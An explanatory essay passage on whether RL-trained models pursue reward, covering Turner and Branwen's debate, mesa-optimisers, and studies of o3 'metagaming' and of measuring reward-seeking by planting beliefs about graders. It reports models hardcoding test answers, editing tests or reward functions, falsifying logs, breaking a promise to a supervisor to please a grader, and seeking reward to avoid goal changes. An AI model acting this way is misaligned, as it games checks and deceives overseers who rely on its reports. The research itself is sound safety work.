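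Training can also replace planning with habit, because planning takes a lot of computation. Branwen notes that once the slot-machine network has learned when to switch, a one-line rule based on recent rewards could do the same job. To distinguish planning from habit, he suggests moving the reward and telling the agent about the change. An agent that plans can go straight to the new place, while one that relies on habit has to fail at the old place first.

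Branwen is right that a trained network can pursue reward, but his example makes this unusually easy because the slot-machine network receives each reward as an input. A PPO-trained chatbot doesn't receive its score, so it could pursue reward only by guessing what the grader will rate highly. Turner and Branwen also agree more than their tone suggests. Turner accepts that reward can become a policy's goal, and Branwen says that whether it does depends on the training data, the environment and the amount of computation.

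Turner and Branwen disagreed more sharply about AlphaZero, whose tree search mostly stops before the end of the game and relies on a network to evaluate the positions it reaches. Turner argued that the system as a whole doesn't optimise reward, because the network's evaluations might track something that correlated with winning in the past, such as capturing pieces. He would agree that reward was the target if the system chose its moves mainly by searching on the actual reward. Branwen replied that the network is only a cache for the search. If the search runs for long enough, it reaches the ends of games, where the rules give the true result, and the network's errors stop mattering. He also noted that Go programs that are ahead will give up territory to make a narrow win safer, which makes sense if they optimise only for winning.

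Suppose the network values capturing a rook at 0.6 and a quiet move at 0.3, but the capture lets the opponent force checkmate five moves later. A search three moves deep repeats the network's mistake and takes the rook. A search deep enough to reach the checkmate values the capture at −1 and plays the quiet move. Turner describes the shallower search and Branwen the deeper one. AlphaZero's 800 simulations give some of each, depending on how close the game is to its end. Branwen's claim about the limit is correct, but no computer can search chess to the end from the opening. Even KataGo, a superhuman Go program with a similar design, loses to opponents trained to exploit its misjudgements.

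RLHF has no equivalent of the rules of chess to correct the reward model, so a longer search can make over-optimisation worse.

### Search without reward-seeking, and the reverse

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designers, rather than the cap itself, searched for a way to do this.

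Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, and its goal the mesa-objective. They worry that this goal may match the reward in training but differ from it elsewhere. So researchers who found that a network was searching would still have to find out what it was searching for. Turner's test identifies what a system pursues but doesn't show whether it searches.

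All four combinations are possible:

| System | Does it search? | What guides its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n with a reward model | Yes | The reward model's score |
| The Sokoban network | Yes, in a specialised way | Getting boxes onto targets |
| The slot-machine network | No | The rewards it has received |
| A policy that hedges by habit because labellers liked it | No | A reinforced response to the prompt |

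The Sokoban network tends to take whichever route connects first, which can reduce its reward. The network may not fully meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because researchers found no clear representation of how good a whole plan is. The slot-machine network follows reward without looking ahead.

A model can learn to search even if the algorithm that trains it doesn't, as the Sokoban agents did when they learned to plan from an algorithm closely related to PPO. PPO also maximises reward, but the models it trains don't necessarily seek it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example in which an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to pursue the coin or the reward.

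A model can also seek reward as a means to something else. For example, a mesa-optimiser that understood its training might try to score well so that developers wouldn't change its goal. Højmark and colleagues call this instrumental reward-seeking, as opposed to terminal reward-seeking, where the model values reward or a grader's approval for its own sake. The two can look identical while a grader is present, but an instrumental reward-seeker would have no reason to keep pleasing a grader that could no longer affect what it cares about.

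### Models that reason about their graders

Language models often cheat on coding tasks, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. Turner calls this specification gaming, and argues that it isn't evidence that a model is pursuing the reward signal itself, because the model's goal might only be to pass the tests. In an Anthropic experiment he cites, researchers trained Claude on a series of tasks it could game, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. It edited the function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

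The line between the two is blurry, however. Turner draws it in *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, and one commenter there suggests that tampering with a function could also count as specification gaming if the task was to make the function return a low value.

What models write about their graders is more direct evidence. In March 2026, OpenAI described a reinforcement learning run from the training of its reasoning model o3, before any safety training. As the run went on, the model wrote more about how its work might be graded or monitored, which the researchers call metagaming. In alignment tests, the share of responses that mentioned being in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, though the model hadn't trained on such tasks.

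In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming increased while the length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so the model wasn't simply writing more about everything. Incentives also mattered. As training went on, the model reasoned about the evaluation much more when the instructions said that a high score would stop it from being deployed, but not when they said that a low score would.

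This reasoning also appears outside alignment tests. In a discussion of the work, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, one of the researchers says that the model is often about as preoccupied with the grader on ordinary coding tasks as in those tests. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that the model increasingly followed hints about reward over direct instructions as training went on.

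But a model can think about a grader without trying to please it, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in a shorter account of their study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. It might work out what the grader rewards and ignore it. The OpenAI researchers found metagaming alongside both good and bad behaviour, and couldn't determine the model's motives from its reasoning. By the time o3 was released, metagaming in the log test had fallen from 54.9% to 2.7% of responses, and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have come to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

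### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues tried to get around this problem by changing the model's beliefs and watching what it did. They fine-tuned it on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described the grader's preferences as fact, because a capable model might suspect a test if the prompt simply stated them.

Suppose the documents say that the grader likes one style of code, and the model starts using it. It might be trying to please the grader, or it might have inferred that users like that style too. The team therefore trained two copies of each model. In one, the grader $G$ prefers a behaviour $f$ and a rival authority $D$, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the other, their preferences are swapped. The measure of reward-seeking is

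$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $R$ is how often a copy shows the behaviour. A positive result means that the model tends to side with the grader.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a tool it needs to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise at two points in the o3 run.

| What the documents said | Early in training | Late in training |
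|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Put another way, the change in belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by about 68 late. The team found a similar pattern in the log test. As training went on, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences on neutral questions of coding style, while its preferences between the other authorities changed much less.

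The team checked the method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained with test-based rewards until they learned to edit the test files. After this training, the average gap in the grader's favour on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The method did less well on a model the team had trained to please users, which still slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

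This is good evidence that the late o3 model's behaviour depended on what it believed the grader rewarded, and some evidence against Turner's forecast. When the documents described a grader that rewarded honesty, the late model usually gave up on the task, although it had also read that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. But Turner would count himself wrong only if the system chose reward over the task in many different settings and also tried to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with it.

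The experiment can't distinguish terminal from instrumental reward-seeking, and it doesn't test for search. The model could compare the likely scores of several actions, or it could have a simple habit of doing whatever it remembers the grader liking. In some of its written reasoning, the model does weigh what the grader would accept before choosing an action, but the team selected those examples by hand.

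The trend across training also comes from a single run, measured mostly on short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that reward-seeking may depend on the setting, so that a model trained on code attends to graders when it writes code, while a chat model trained with RLHF might do so mainly in conversation. They didn't test a chat model of that kind.
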